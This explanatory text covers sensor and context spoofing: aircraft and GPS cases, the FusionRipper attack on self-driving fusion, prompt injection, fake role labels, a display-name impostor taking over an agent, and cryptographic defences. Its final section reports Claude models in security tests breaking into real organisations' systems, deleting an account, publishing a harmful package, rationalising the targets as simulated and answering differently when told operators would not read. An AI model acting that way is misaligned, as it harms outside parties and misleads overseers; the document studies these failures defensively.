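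Boeing's simulator tests for this analysis did not include an MCAS command that ran to the full 2.5 degrees. The original design had allowed only 0.6 degrees, and Boeing raised the limit after flight tests at low speeds. The tests also left out repeated commands and the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor would set off. Boeing had analysed a failure of both angle sensors and found it extremely improbable, but the failure of one was enough to trigger MCAS wrongly.

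### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved a modified design in November 2020. The main changes to MCAS work in sequence, each limiting the damage if the previous one fails.

The software now compares the two angle sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This would have blocked MCAS in both accidents. As with the two thermometers in the earlier discussion of voting, comparing two sensors can't show which one is right, so the aircraft flies without MCAS when they disagree. Pilots then lose the heavier column feel that Boeing added MCAS to provide in rare manoeuvres. The FAA required tests of how the aircraft stalls with and without MCAS, and found that it met the rules in both cases.

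The comparison can't detect an error that both sensors share. If the same repair shop set both 21 degrees too high, they would agree. MCAS can therefore now activate only once each time the angle becomes high. The trim switch no longer resets it, and it can activate again only after the angle returns to a low value. Two sensors stuck at a high reading would produce one nose-down command instead of a series.

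Two sensors that moved together between high and low readings could still trigger several MCAS commands. A further change therefore requires MCAS to stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone. This protection works whatever the cause of the false reading, without an estimate of how likely the error is. It resembles the limits on bad advice in the ski rental problem, although here the limit sacrifices little performance because MCAS rarely needs to move the stabiliser that far.

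These checks would not help if the computer received correct angles but issued a wrong command, so Boeing also made the two flight-control computers monitor each other's trim commands. It activated the missing alert on all aircraft and revised the procedures and training for pilots. Airlines had to test both angle sensors on every aircraft before it flew again. The FAA's main requirement was that safety after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

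### False satellite positions in flight

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from satellites at known positions. It uses at least four signals to calculate its latitude, longitude, altitude and the exact time. False signals can therefore corrupt an aircraft's calculated position and its clock together.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise. The receiver usually reports that it has no position, so the crew know the signal is missing. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, and the receiver may report a wrong position without warning. Much of the interference that reaches airliners comes from military efforts to confuse drones and missiles near conflict zones, so the airliner may not be the intended target.

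The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, said in 2025 that losses of the GPS signal rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024, and that reported spoofing incidents rose by 500 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Some of the increase in spoofing incidents may reflect better reporting, since crews have to recognise spoofing before they can report it.

A false position can cause errors in other aircraft systems, including terrain warnings. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warns the pilots to pull up if they are flying towards a mountain. A false position can trigger this warning over the sea at cruising altitude. It can also suppress a true warning by placing the aircraft over flat land when it is approaching high ground. False alarms do harm even when they cause no dangerous manoeuvre,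 because pilots who learn to ignore them may also ignore a real warning.

A false time is harder to notice than a false position. In a case security researchers described in 2024, spoofed satellite signals set an airliner's clocks forward by years. The aircraft lost access to its encrypted communications, which depend on digital certificates that expire, and the airline had to ground it for weeks while engineers reset its systems.

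The European Union Aviation Safety Agency advises crews near affected areas to check their position against radio beacons on the ground, and airlines to make sure that landing approaches that do not rely on satellites are available. Aircraft can also use inertial sensors, which track position from acceleration and rotation without outside signals. But their error grows over time, and many aircraft correct it using satellite positions. If the system accepts a spoofed position as a correction, the inertial position may already be wrong when the crew need to fall back on it.

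Some airports had stopped paying to maintain ground-based alternatives to GPS. Approaches to Tartu in Estonia depended on GPS, so Finnair suspended its service there for about a month after interference forced two flights to turn back in April 2024. The interference endangered nobody on those flights, because the crews recognised it and returned to Helsinki, but the region lost its air link until another kind of approach was ready.

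Authentication can help receivers reject some false signals. In July 2025, the European satellite system Galileo began an operational service that signs its navigation messages, so a suitable receiver can verify that the data came from Galileo. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. The signature remains valid, but the delay changes the position the receiver calculates.

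### How a self-driving car combines its sensors

A self-driving car has to know its position to within a few tens of centimetres to stay in its lane. Many systems combine satellite positions with data from lidar and inertial sensors, a method called sensor fusion. Lidar measures distances to nearby objects with laser pulses, and the car matches the result against a detailed map. Inertial sensors fill the gaps between satellite and lidar measurements.

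The usual method, a Kalman filter, predicts the car's position from its recent motion and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. It gives more weight to sources with less estimated uncertainty. In the simplest case, with two independent estimates of the position across the road, the weight on the satellite position is:

w = σ_L² / (σ_L² + σ_S²)

Here σ_S is the system's estimate of the typical error in the satellite position, and σ_L is its estimate of the typical error in the position from lidar and inertial data together. If σ_S is 30 centimetres and σ_L is 10 centimetres, the satellite position gets a weight of 0.1, so a false position one metre to the left moves the combined estimate by 10 centimetres. On a stretch of road with few distinctive objects, lidar may match the map poorly, and σ_L may rise to 60 centimetres. The satellite position then gets a weight of 0.8,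 and the same false position moves the estimate by 80 centimetres.

This behaviour is correct if errors are accidental and the uncertainty estimates are accurate. But σ_S describes the usual error in positions from genuine satellite signals. A receiver that has locked on to strong, consistent false signals may report a small uncertainty, so the filter can give a spoofed position as much weight as a genuine one.

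Fusion systems also reject measurements that are too far from the current estimate. This protects against a sudden jump, such as a satellite position that places the car in the next street. The protection weakens if a series of smaller errors has already shifted the estimate. The false satellite positions are then close to the estimate, and the system may reject correct lidar measurements because they are too far from it.

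### The FusionRipper study

In 2020, Shen, Won and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, demonstrated this problem in *Drift with Devil*, a study of the fusion system in Baidu Apollo, a widely used software platform for self-driving cars. Many engineers had regarded fusion, which combines position data from several sources, as a defence against satellite spoofing because an attacker who controls one source still has to overcome the others.

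The researchers found that the defence usually held but weakened briefly when the other sources were uncertain. During these periods, false satellite positions could dominate the estimate, and the system would then reject lidar as the outlier. Their method, FusionRipper, detected these periods and increased the error in the false positions only then.

The researchers tested the attack in simulation on six recordings of sensor data from real drives. When they tuned it to each recording, it made the car leave the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and move into the path of oncoming traffic in at least 91.3 per cent. When they chose the settings in advance, as a real attacker would have to, the average success rate was still above 80 per cent for both goals.

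These figures come from one version of one system and a small number of recordings, and the researchers did not spoof a car on a public road. An attacker would also have to track the target closely and transmit convincing signals to it, which is illegal and technically difficult. The results do show that multiple sensors do not always protect a car from false readings by one of them. Unlike voting, which limits each sensor's influence, this kind of fusion is designed to let one source dominate when the others seem poor.

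Lane markings offer a further check. A camera can measure how far the car is from the edge of its lane, and spoofing the satellite position doesn't affect that measurement. If the fused position places the car in the middle of the lane while the camera shows it drifting over the line, the car can slow down and stop. But snow or heavy rain can hide the markings and may also make lidar less certain, so the check could be unavailable when the car most needs it.

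### A broken sensor and a patient attacker

If a car's lidar is weak for 1 per cent of its driving time, and its satellite receiver fails independently of the lidar, about one receiver failure in a hundred will begin while lidar is weak. An attacker who can tell when lidar is weak can start every attack then, so the same error in the satellite position becomes a hundred times as likely to coincide with weak lidar.

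The redesigned MAX has a similar limit. It compares two angle sensors, which protects well against a bird strike or a bad repair that affects one side, because such accidents rarely give both sensors the same error. The comparison would do little against someone who could falsify both readings together, although the cap on the stabiliser's movement would still leave the pilots in control. To prepare a car for an attacker, engineers have to find the places where lidar and the cameras perform worst and inject false satellite positions there.

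## Language models told the date and who is speaking

Language models usually receive context signals, including the date and the role labels that mark who is speaking, as text in the prompt. A correct date makes some models' answers more current, and role labels help a model choose between conflicting instructions. But the model reads these signals along with the rest of the prompt, so anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to imitate them.

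Software outside the model can check where a message came from before the model's output leads to any action. Researchers have designed several such checks but have published few detailed tests of them.

### How an application assembles a prompt

Suppose a railway company runs an assistant that sells tickets. Before the conversation starts, the company's software writes a system prompt that describes the assistant's job, gives today's date and the customer's city, and lists two tools, one for searching timetables and one for booking. The customer asks for a train to York tomorrow morning. The model works out tomorrow's date and returns a request to use the timetable tool for that date. The company's software runs the search and adds the result to the prompt, and the model uses it to write an answer. If the system prompt gave the wrong date, the assistant would search for trains on the wrong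 day, even if the timetable were accurate.

The prompt now contains text from the company, the customer and the timetable service. A chat template, a small program that comes with the model, joins these pieces into one sequence and labels each with its role.

A model may be given a date that the developer didn't write. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) report in *The Date You Didn't Set* that the templates of many open models, including some from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, automatically insert a date, almost always the current one. Companies that run models on their own servers may also add the date. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) show in *Dating the Model* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 stated the correct date even though the user-controlled part of the prompt didn't contain it.

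### When a date improves an answer

A model's training text ends at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. If a fact changed shortly before the cutoff, the training text may state the old fact far more often than the new one. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) studied this problem using a reform that reduced Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City.

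The researchers first tested whether 67 models knew the new provinces by asking about old addresses in questions that mentioned the reform. At least 20 did. But when a question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 per cent of their answers. Adding only the month and year brought six models to 100 per cent, but others gained much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20 per cent with the date and 78 per cent when the question named the reform, so it had learned many of the new provinces but rarely used them when given only a date.

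The position of the date also mattered. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt and switched off step-by-step reasoning. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of answers. Most models gave fewer outdated answers when the date was in the question instead. When models could reason first and the question asked for the answer "as of" the date, seven of eight gave no outdated answers. The researchers planned these comparisons after seeing earlier results and ran each only once, so small differences mean little. Even so, developers have some reason to repeat the date next to any question that depends on it.

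A date in the template did seem to help Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Naming the reform raised its score by 61 percentage points when the researchers removed the date, but by only 17 points when they left it in, apparently because the date had already produced much of the improvement. Phan and Nguyen also summarise mixed results from other teams. In one experiment, a one-line date restored the newer answer in 61 to 81 per cent of cases where a model had favoured an outdated one. In another, stating both the date and the model's knowledge cutoff brought mostly small gains.

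A true date can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Some provinces kept their names, so the old province was still the right answer for addresses there. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 wrongly placed some of these addresses in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points. Suppose, hypothetically, that a date raises accuracy by 80 points on facts that have changed and lowers it by 20 points on facts that haven't. Including the date would then raise overall accuracy only if more than a fifth of the questions concerned changed facts.

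The date a model is given can change its accuracy even on questions that don't depend on the date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models the same questions with every date in 2024. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by an average of 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests and 7.8 points on a mathematics test. It would usually differ less between two ordinary dates. No date was consistently better across models or tests.

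Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. When Zahran and colleagues compared answers given under pairs of plausible dates, a median of 6.6 per cent switched between right and wrong, but accuracy typically moved by 2.3 points because the switches largely cancelled out. Both teams advise researchers to fix the date during tests and report it. An assistant that sells train tickets needs the real date, so its developers have to accept this variation or leave the date out of requests that don't need it.

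### Correct dates that models reject

People use a model after its training text ends, so the true date is later than nearly everything it has learned from, and the model may treat that date as a mistake. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy correctly told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, and that Gemini 3 rejected this until it could see the year for itself. In *Time craziness from the past*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that Gemini assumed a different date even when the system prompt stated the right one, while another reply describes a case where stating the date worked.

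In terms of Bayes' rule, a model that disbelieves a correct date in its prompt started with too low a probability for that date, and one unsupported sentence wasn't enough to overcome it. Some doubt is reasonable, because a user can type any date. The application can let the model check the date by querying a clock or searching recent news.

A clearly false date can also make a model refuse unrelated questions. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most changed models' output. With a date in the year 3846, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.5 percentage points lower on an exam-style test. With dates in 1941 and 1963, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored about 20 points lower on two tests. The drops came mostly from refusals triggered by the date. The models had good reason to doubt these dates, but not to refuse exam questions that had nothing to do with them. Four other models showed no statistically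 significant losses. Two dates that a badly set clock might supply, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, affected accuracy about as much as ordinary dates.

A prompt can also contain two conflicting dates. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports telling several models to act as if the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, apparently because OpenAI's servers had added their own date. In another thread, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that OpenAI's added text gives GPT-5.4 a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, although one user got it to provide news from as late as June 2025. These reports are informal, but if they are accurate, developers would find such errors hard to correct because they can't edit the provider's text. A later section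 describes a more serious false statement, that Claude models had no internet access.

### How models learn to rank instructions

When instructions conflict, a model can rank them by the channel they came through. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the rankings in several companies' documents, and the table gives a shortened version.

| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Fixed rules from the company that trained the model |
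| Full | System prompt from the company that runs the model |
| High | Instructions from the application's developer |
| Medium | Messages from the user |
| None | Tool results, web pages, uploaded files and quoted text |

Companies train models to follow a ranking like this, known as the instruction hierarchy, by showing them conflicting instructions and rewarding them for following the higher-ranked one. For example, a customer asks the railway assistant to summarise a web page that contains an order to email the customer's details to a stranger. Training rewards the model for summarising the page and ignoring the order. After many such examples, the model should handle new conflicts in the same way.

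This training is meant to protect against prompt injection, in which text from an outsider acts as an instruction. Damianakis and Psounis consider the training a mitigation, not a fix, and cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data. They also report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said since late 2025 that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it. The method also requires a lot of security data and retraining the model, as Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) note in *A2AS*, so a developer who rents a model from another company can't easily add it.

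Developers can instead state the ranking in the prompt. Shkolnikov (2026) did this in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, using an unmodified copy of Google's Gemma 4 26B. Separate calls to the model first rewrote the less trusted pieces of text as plain facts, leaving out any commands. The software then put each piece of text in a labelled block, with instructions on how far to trust each label. The system resisted 94 per cent of a set of attacks reserved for testing, up from 27 per cent, while the quality of its ordinary answers fell by about 4 per cent. It resisted 87 per cent of attacks adapted to the defence. These results come from a single model.

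Ranking instructions by priority doesn't establish which facts are true. In the Vietnamese test, a date in the user's question often had more effect than the same date in the system prompt, although the system prompt ranks higher. The ranking also protects the model only if the role labels are genuine.

### Why text can imitate a label

A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The labels that show who is speaking are part of that sequence. Software can reserve certain tokens for genuine labels and remove them from users' messages, but an outsider can still write ordinary text that looks like a label. The model has learned from examples what a labelled conversation looks like, so text with a similar layout can affect it in a similar way to genuine labels.

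Attackers can make injected instructions look like a system notice, an earlier part of the conversation, a field of trusted data or the output of a tool. Damianakis and Psounis call this structural spoofing, one of six classes in PIAtlas, their catalogue of the ways attackers construct injected instructions. For example, a web page about engineering works might include a passage laid out like a notice from the railway company's own system. PIAtlas puts claims of authority made in plain sentences in a different class. A later section covers users' unsupported claims about who they are.

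Structural spoofing can undermine the instruction hierarchy, because a model that has learned to give the system prompt more weight may also give more weight to a convincing imitation of one. Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that fake labels inside tool results can override the hierarchy.

Most prompt injections fail. Across two public competitions, about 2 per cent of distinct submissions achieved their goal, counting all types of attack. But an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 87 per cent.

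### A display name that passed for the owner's

An impostor may not need to imitate a role label if the application identifies people by something they can edit, such as a display name. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a case from a two-week study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who tested AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and send messages, on a framework called OpenClaw. Someone changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner, contacted the agent in a new chat channel and gained full control of the agent.

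A display name is weak evidence of identity because users choose it themselves. Chat services usually also give each account a fixed identifier, so the information needed to expose the impostor was probably available, as the second angle sensor was on the 737 MAX.

Maiti describes a remedy for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The software that runs each agent attaches a metadata envelope to every incoming message, giving the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the message's route. The prompt instructs the model to take these facts only from the envelope. The software marks display names, quoted messages and tool results as untrusted, and a further rule instructs the model to ignore any user text that resembles metadata.

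With this design, an impostor can still copy the owner's name, but the envelope shows a different sender. The framework has to take the sender's identity from the fixed account identifier. If it used the display name instead, the false name would appear under a more trusted label.

The model must also follow the instructions about the envelope, which is why Maiti calls this layer the "most brittle" of the design's four. The other three isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, keep passwords and keys out of its reach, and block connections to unapproved addresses. Because they restrict the agent from outside, they would limit the damage even if an impostor fooled the model. Maiti reports on 90 days of security work, including exposed passwords that the company found and removed, but doesn't compare how often impostors succeeded before and after the company added the envelope, so the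 effect on impersonation is unknown.

### Integrity hashes on prompts

An envelope shows who sent a message, but software may alter the message or its envelope before the model reads them. A hash, which is a short code calculated from a text, can reveal such changes because changing even one letter almost always produces a different code.

A2AS, the security framework that Neelou and colleagues propose, puts each user message and tool result between tags that contain a hash. The software calculates the hash from the message's content, origin and other metadata, and checks it before the model processes the message. If a customer asks for two tickets and a program changes "two" to "twelve" on the way, the hash no longer matches. The developer can set the software to reject the message and record the details for investigation.

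Anyone can run a standard hash function, so an attacker who altered the message could also calculate a matching hash. The calculation has to include a secret key to prevent this. Neelou and colleagues compare their design to HMAC, a keyed method that many web services use, but their description of the calculation doesn't mention a key.

A valid hash also doesn't make the message safe to follow. In one illustration in the A2AS paper, an email tool returns a week's messages, one of which contains a hostile instruction. The tool's result has its own hash, which is valid because nobody changed the result after the tool returned it. A separate instruction tells the model to treat the emails as untrusted, and the model leaves the hostile text out of its report. The illustration shows how the design is meant to work, not how often a real model would leave the text out. The paper leaves it to later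 research to measure how well A2AS protects the prompt.

### One message through an authenticated context

An agent may work on a task for hours, and an attacker could alter its history of earlier steps instead of the newest message. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a way to protect this history, which includes the conversation, tool results and intermediate work. Each record in the "authenticated context" has one owner, a sequence number and a chain of hashes. The design relies on digital signatures, which the signer creates with a private key and others can verify with the matching public key.

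Suppose a manager called Alice asks an agent to analyse the quarterly sales data. Her message passes through these steps:

1. Alice logs in, and an identity service confirms her account. The system creates a context bound to her, with sequence number 0 and a first hash, H₀, of its initial state.
2. Alice sends her request. The agent's software attaches a policy that allows it to read sales files and forbids it to read passwords, then signs the request and the policy together.
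3. The model proposes opening the sales report. The software turns this proposal into a new signed request that includes the sequence number and a link to Alice's original message. The new request can add restrictions to the original policy but can't remove any.
4. A checking program between the agent and its tools verifies the signature and the sequence number, then compares the requested file with the policy. It refuses the request if any check fails.
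5. The tool opens the report and signs the result. The software adds the result to the context, raises the sequence number to 1 and calculates a new hash.

The new hash is:

H₁ = SHA256(H₀ ‖ σ ‖ result)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, σ is the request's signature, and ‖ means joining end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an entry changes every later hash.

If an attacker inserts a line into the record stating that Alice is an administrator, the recalculated hash won't match the stored one, and no signed request will account for the new line. If the attacker resends the old request to open the report, the checking program rejects it because its sequence number is 0 and the context is now at 1. A colleague, Bob, can't add to the record from his own account because the context belongs to Alice. The impostor with the copied display name would fail in the same way,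 as long as the identity service checked the account and not the name.

An instruction hidden inside the sales report is harder to stop. The tool returned that text, so the text's signature and hash are valid. If the model follows the instruction, the policy blocks a request for a password file, but a request for a different sales file, which the policy allows, could pass every cryptographic check. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does "not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

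They prove that a later request can never gain permissions the original lacked. This guarantee holds whatever the model writes, but it depends on secure keys and a well-written policy. They also report that the system detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8 per cent overhead.

The detection result is hard to assess because the paper doesn't state the number of tests and leaves the full details to appendices planned for later publication. If there was one test in each of the six categories, six successes would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true detection rate as low as 61 per cent. With 300 successes in 300 tests, that lower limit would be 99 per cent. One category consists of reworded attacks, and the optional check that compares a request's meaning with Alice's original message is advisory and doesn't block requests. Rajagopalan also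 works for the company behind the platform used to build the system, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Why the check must happen outside the model

A developer could put the hashes and signatures in the prompt and ask the model to verify them. Language models can't reliably calculate a SHA-256 hash without a tool, so many of the answers would be guesses. An attacker could also inject text into the message that instructs the model to skip the check, or that imitates a record showing the message had already passed.

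Shkolnikov argues more generally that an instruction to a language model does not qualify as a reference monitor, a program that decides whether each operation may go ahead. A reference monitor must resist tampering, run every time and be small enough for people to verify completely. An instruction meets none of these conditions, since later text can override it and the model may overlook it. Asking the model to review its own decision adds little, because it tends to miss the same errors.

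Shkolnikov therefore puts the monitor in ordinary code. The code gives each piece of text a trust level based on the channel it arrived through, regardless of any claims the text contains about itself. Anything derived from several pieces takes the lowest of their levels, so a web page doesn't become more trustworthy when the model combines it with the system prompt. The monitor allows an action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough level. For example, the model could use a train time from a web page, but the monitor would block a payment based on instructions in that page.

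Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change the monitor's decision, provided that the code assigns trust levels correctly and nobody has tampered with it. The proof doesn't cover the text of the model's answers, where Shkolnikov could only measure how well the system resisted attacks. The figures of 94 and 87 per cent come from those measurements. A successful attack could therefore put a false departure time in the answer, but it couldn't buy a ticket.

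### Signed messages that are false

A signed prompt can still be wrong. If a railway company's clock is a day slow, its signed system prompt will give yesterday's date, and a customer who asks for tomorrow's trains will get today's. Someone who has stolen a user's password can also start a properly signed context in that user's name.

To catch errors like these, the information should be checked against a separate source. The company's software could compare its clock with an outside time service, and the assistant could ask the customer to confirm the date of travel before paying. If no second source is available, the assistant can at least tell the user where a claim came from. In one of Shkolnikov's examples, a trusted document about the Sydney Opera House doesn't mention guided tours, but a less trusted web page does. The answer includes the tours and attributes them to a web source.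 In tests, the share of such facts that the system attributed to their source rose from 0 to 92 per cent.

Later summaries can undo this work by keeping a claim but dropping the note that nobody has verified it, as Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement*.

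## Claude models wrongly told they had no internet access

A legitimate operator can unintentionally give a model a context signal that is badly wrong. In tests during 2026, Anthropic told four of its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models could in fact reach the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to complete a fictional exercise.

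The false statement explains part of this behaviour. But in later experiments, one of the models often continued even after noting that its target might be real. Clear instructions about which systems it could attack stopped it more reliably, but their effect faded within a few steps.

### What the prompts told the models

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test skill in computer security. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find secret information called the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released models, because the tests were meant to measure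 what the models could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents in July. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and published a longer assessment. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The prompts falsely stated that the model had no internet access. None of them specified which systems were in scope, meaning part of the exercise and open to attack, which was a serious omission. The false statement was a faulty signal rather than a spoofed one, because the real operator sent it through a channel that models learn to trust. Authentication would have confirmed the sender without correcting the error.

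### How each model responded to signs of reality

The table summarises the harm in each incident and how the model interpreted what it found.

| Model | Runs | Harm outside the exercise | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside organisation's machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |
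| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a real company's web service, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Briefly considered that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered one outside organisation's system and downloaded files | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |

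In three of the incidents, the models looked elsewhere after they could get no further in the exercise. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of another misconfiguration. It tried the command seven more times during the run. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours.

Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs it recognised that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

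Mythos 5 planned to publish a package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that PyPI was simulated. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. When 15 outside systems installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

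The research model was the only one to test at length whether the internet was real. It used about 50,000 tokens on the question and wrongly concluded that the internet was not real. It then mistook neighbouring systems on the network for other contestants' targets.

### The year 2026 as evidence of a simulation

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for its conclusion. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and the systems' calendars showed 2026. The research model also suggested it might be in a sealed replica set in the future. In a later test, a model argued that certificates from 2026 were suspicious because the real year was 2025.

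The previous section described models that rejected a correct date because their training text ended before that date. Here the same mistake helped a model conclude that the companies it might harm did not exist.

The date was poor evidence for that conclusion. Almost any real environment will show a date later than the model's training text, while a simulation may show a current date or an older one. If, say, 90 per cent of simulations show a date after the training text ends, then seeing such a date favours a real environment by only 10 to 9, whereas Mythos 5 took it as evidence of a simulation.

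Anthropic could have removed this argument by giving the correct date in the prompt, but Mythos 5 might have found another. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in which it deliberately gave the model internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model correctly reasoned that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was real. The model still appears to have treated the programmers there as part of the test.

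### A false belief or a reckless model

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. In this account, the models had a false but arguably reasonable belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic details, so such details don't show that a target is real.

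A similar faulty exercise misled another developer's models, which gives this account some support. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found OpenAI models that had mistakenly received internet access in a test. The models broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional company.

By the end of August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a mix of operational and alignment failures. Its September assessment identified two alignment problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. Nathan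 Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company made the misconfiguration argument in a letter to Congress and later walked it back.

A false signal can explain why a model thinks its target is unlikely to be real, but the model must also decide how much risk of harming a stranger to accept. When researchers interrupted a replay of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent without receiving any new evidence. It added that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself.

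Even if the estimate of 5 per cent were accurate, one such decision in 20 would affect a real outsider, while stopping would only have left an exercise unfinished. When Mythos 5 admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back its plans in 7 per cent.

### Whether Mythos 5 misread the evidence

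A model that strongly believes its prompt could reasonably keep believing it after a few signs that the internet is real. Suppose a model is 99 per cent sure that it has no internet access, and each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the probability that the internet is real rises from 1 per cent to about 56 per cent. The signs in these incidents weren't fully independent, because a designer who had built one convincing copy of a website would probably have built others. But Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so it had far more than seven chances to notice.

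To test how the model read this evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72 per cent and didn't address the question in 27 per cent.

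The two figures aren't exactly comparable because, unlike the original model, the copies received a direct question and did not see the prompt's false statement. However, that statement should affect the model's overall conclusion more than its reading of each item. Someone who is almost sure that a banknote is fake can still recognise a genuine watermark as evidence that it is real. Mythos 5 hardly ever acknowledged evidence against its view, which supports the finding of bias.

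The research model showed a smaller gap. Copies judged 66 per cent of its evidence to favour the real internet. In the original run, the model judged 31 per cent that way, called 24 per cent ambiguous and took 38 per cent as signs of a simulation. Some of the evidence did suggest a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. The original mistake was not a fluke, because the model concluded that the internet was simulated in 75 per cent of Anthropic's replays of this part of the run.

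Mythos 5's answers also changed during its run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The figure was about 15 per cent by action 250. It fell almost to zero after the software first replaced the earlier conversation with a summary to save space, and was still near zero when the model published the package. After a second summary, it rose to about 40 per cent. A summary that kept the model's conclusion and dropped its doubts could explain the fall, but not the later rise.

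Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read: it did so in 27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. The promise of privacy should have made no difference if the model's answers depended only on the evidence about the internet.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into sentences. For 19 per cent of the actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down.

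### Changing the evidence in replays

Anthropic also tested whether better evidence would have changed what Mythos 5 did. The researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen and let it continue for five turns, with another Claude model making up the results of Mythos 5's actions. They repeated this many times. Outputs that looked more authentic, for example because they included real certificate details, served as cues that the situation was real.

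When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, these cues raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant for the test, stayed at about 45 per cent. At an earlier point, when the model was only exploring what it could reach, that share was between 74 and 89 per cent, and the cues had no clear effect on it.

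Harmful actions were not less common in the replays with more doubt, which suggests that a false belief was not their main cause. The model sometimes noted that the site was either real or a very complete simulation, and carried on. This result is the assessment's best evidence for recklessness.

In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica. Mythos 5 never continued with its original upload method in these replays, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

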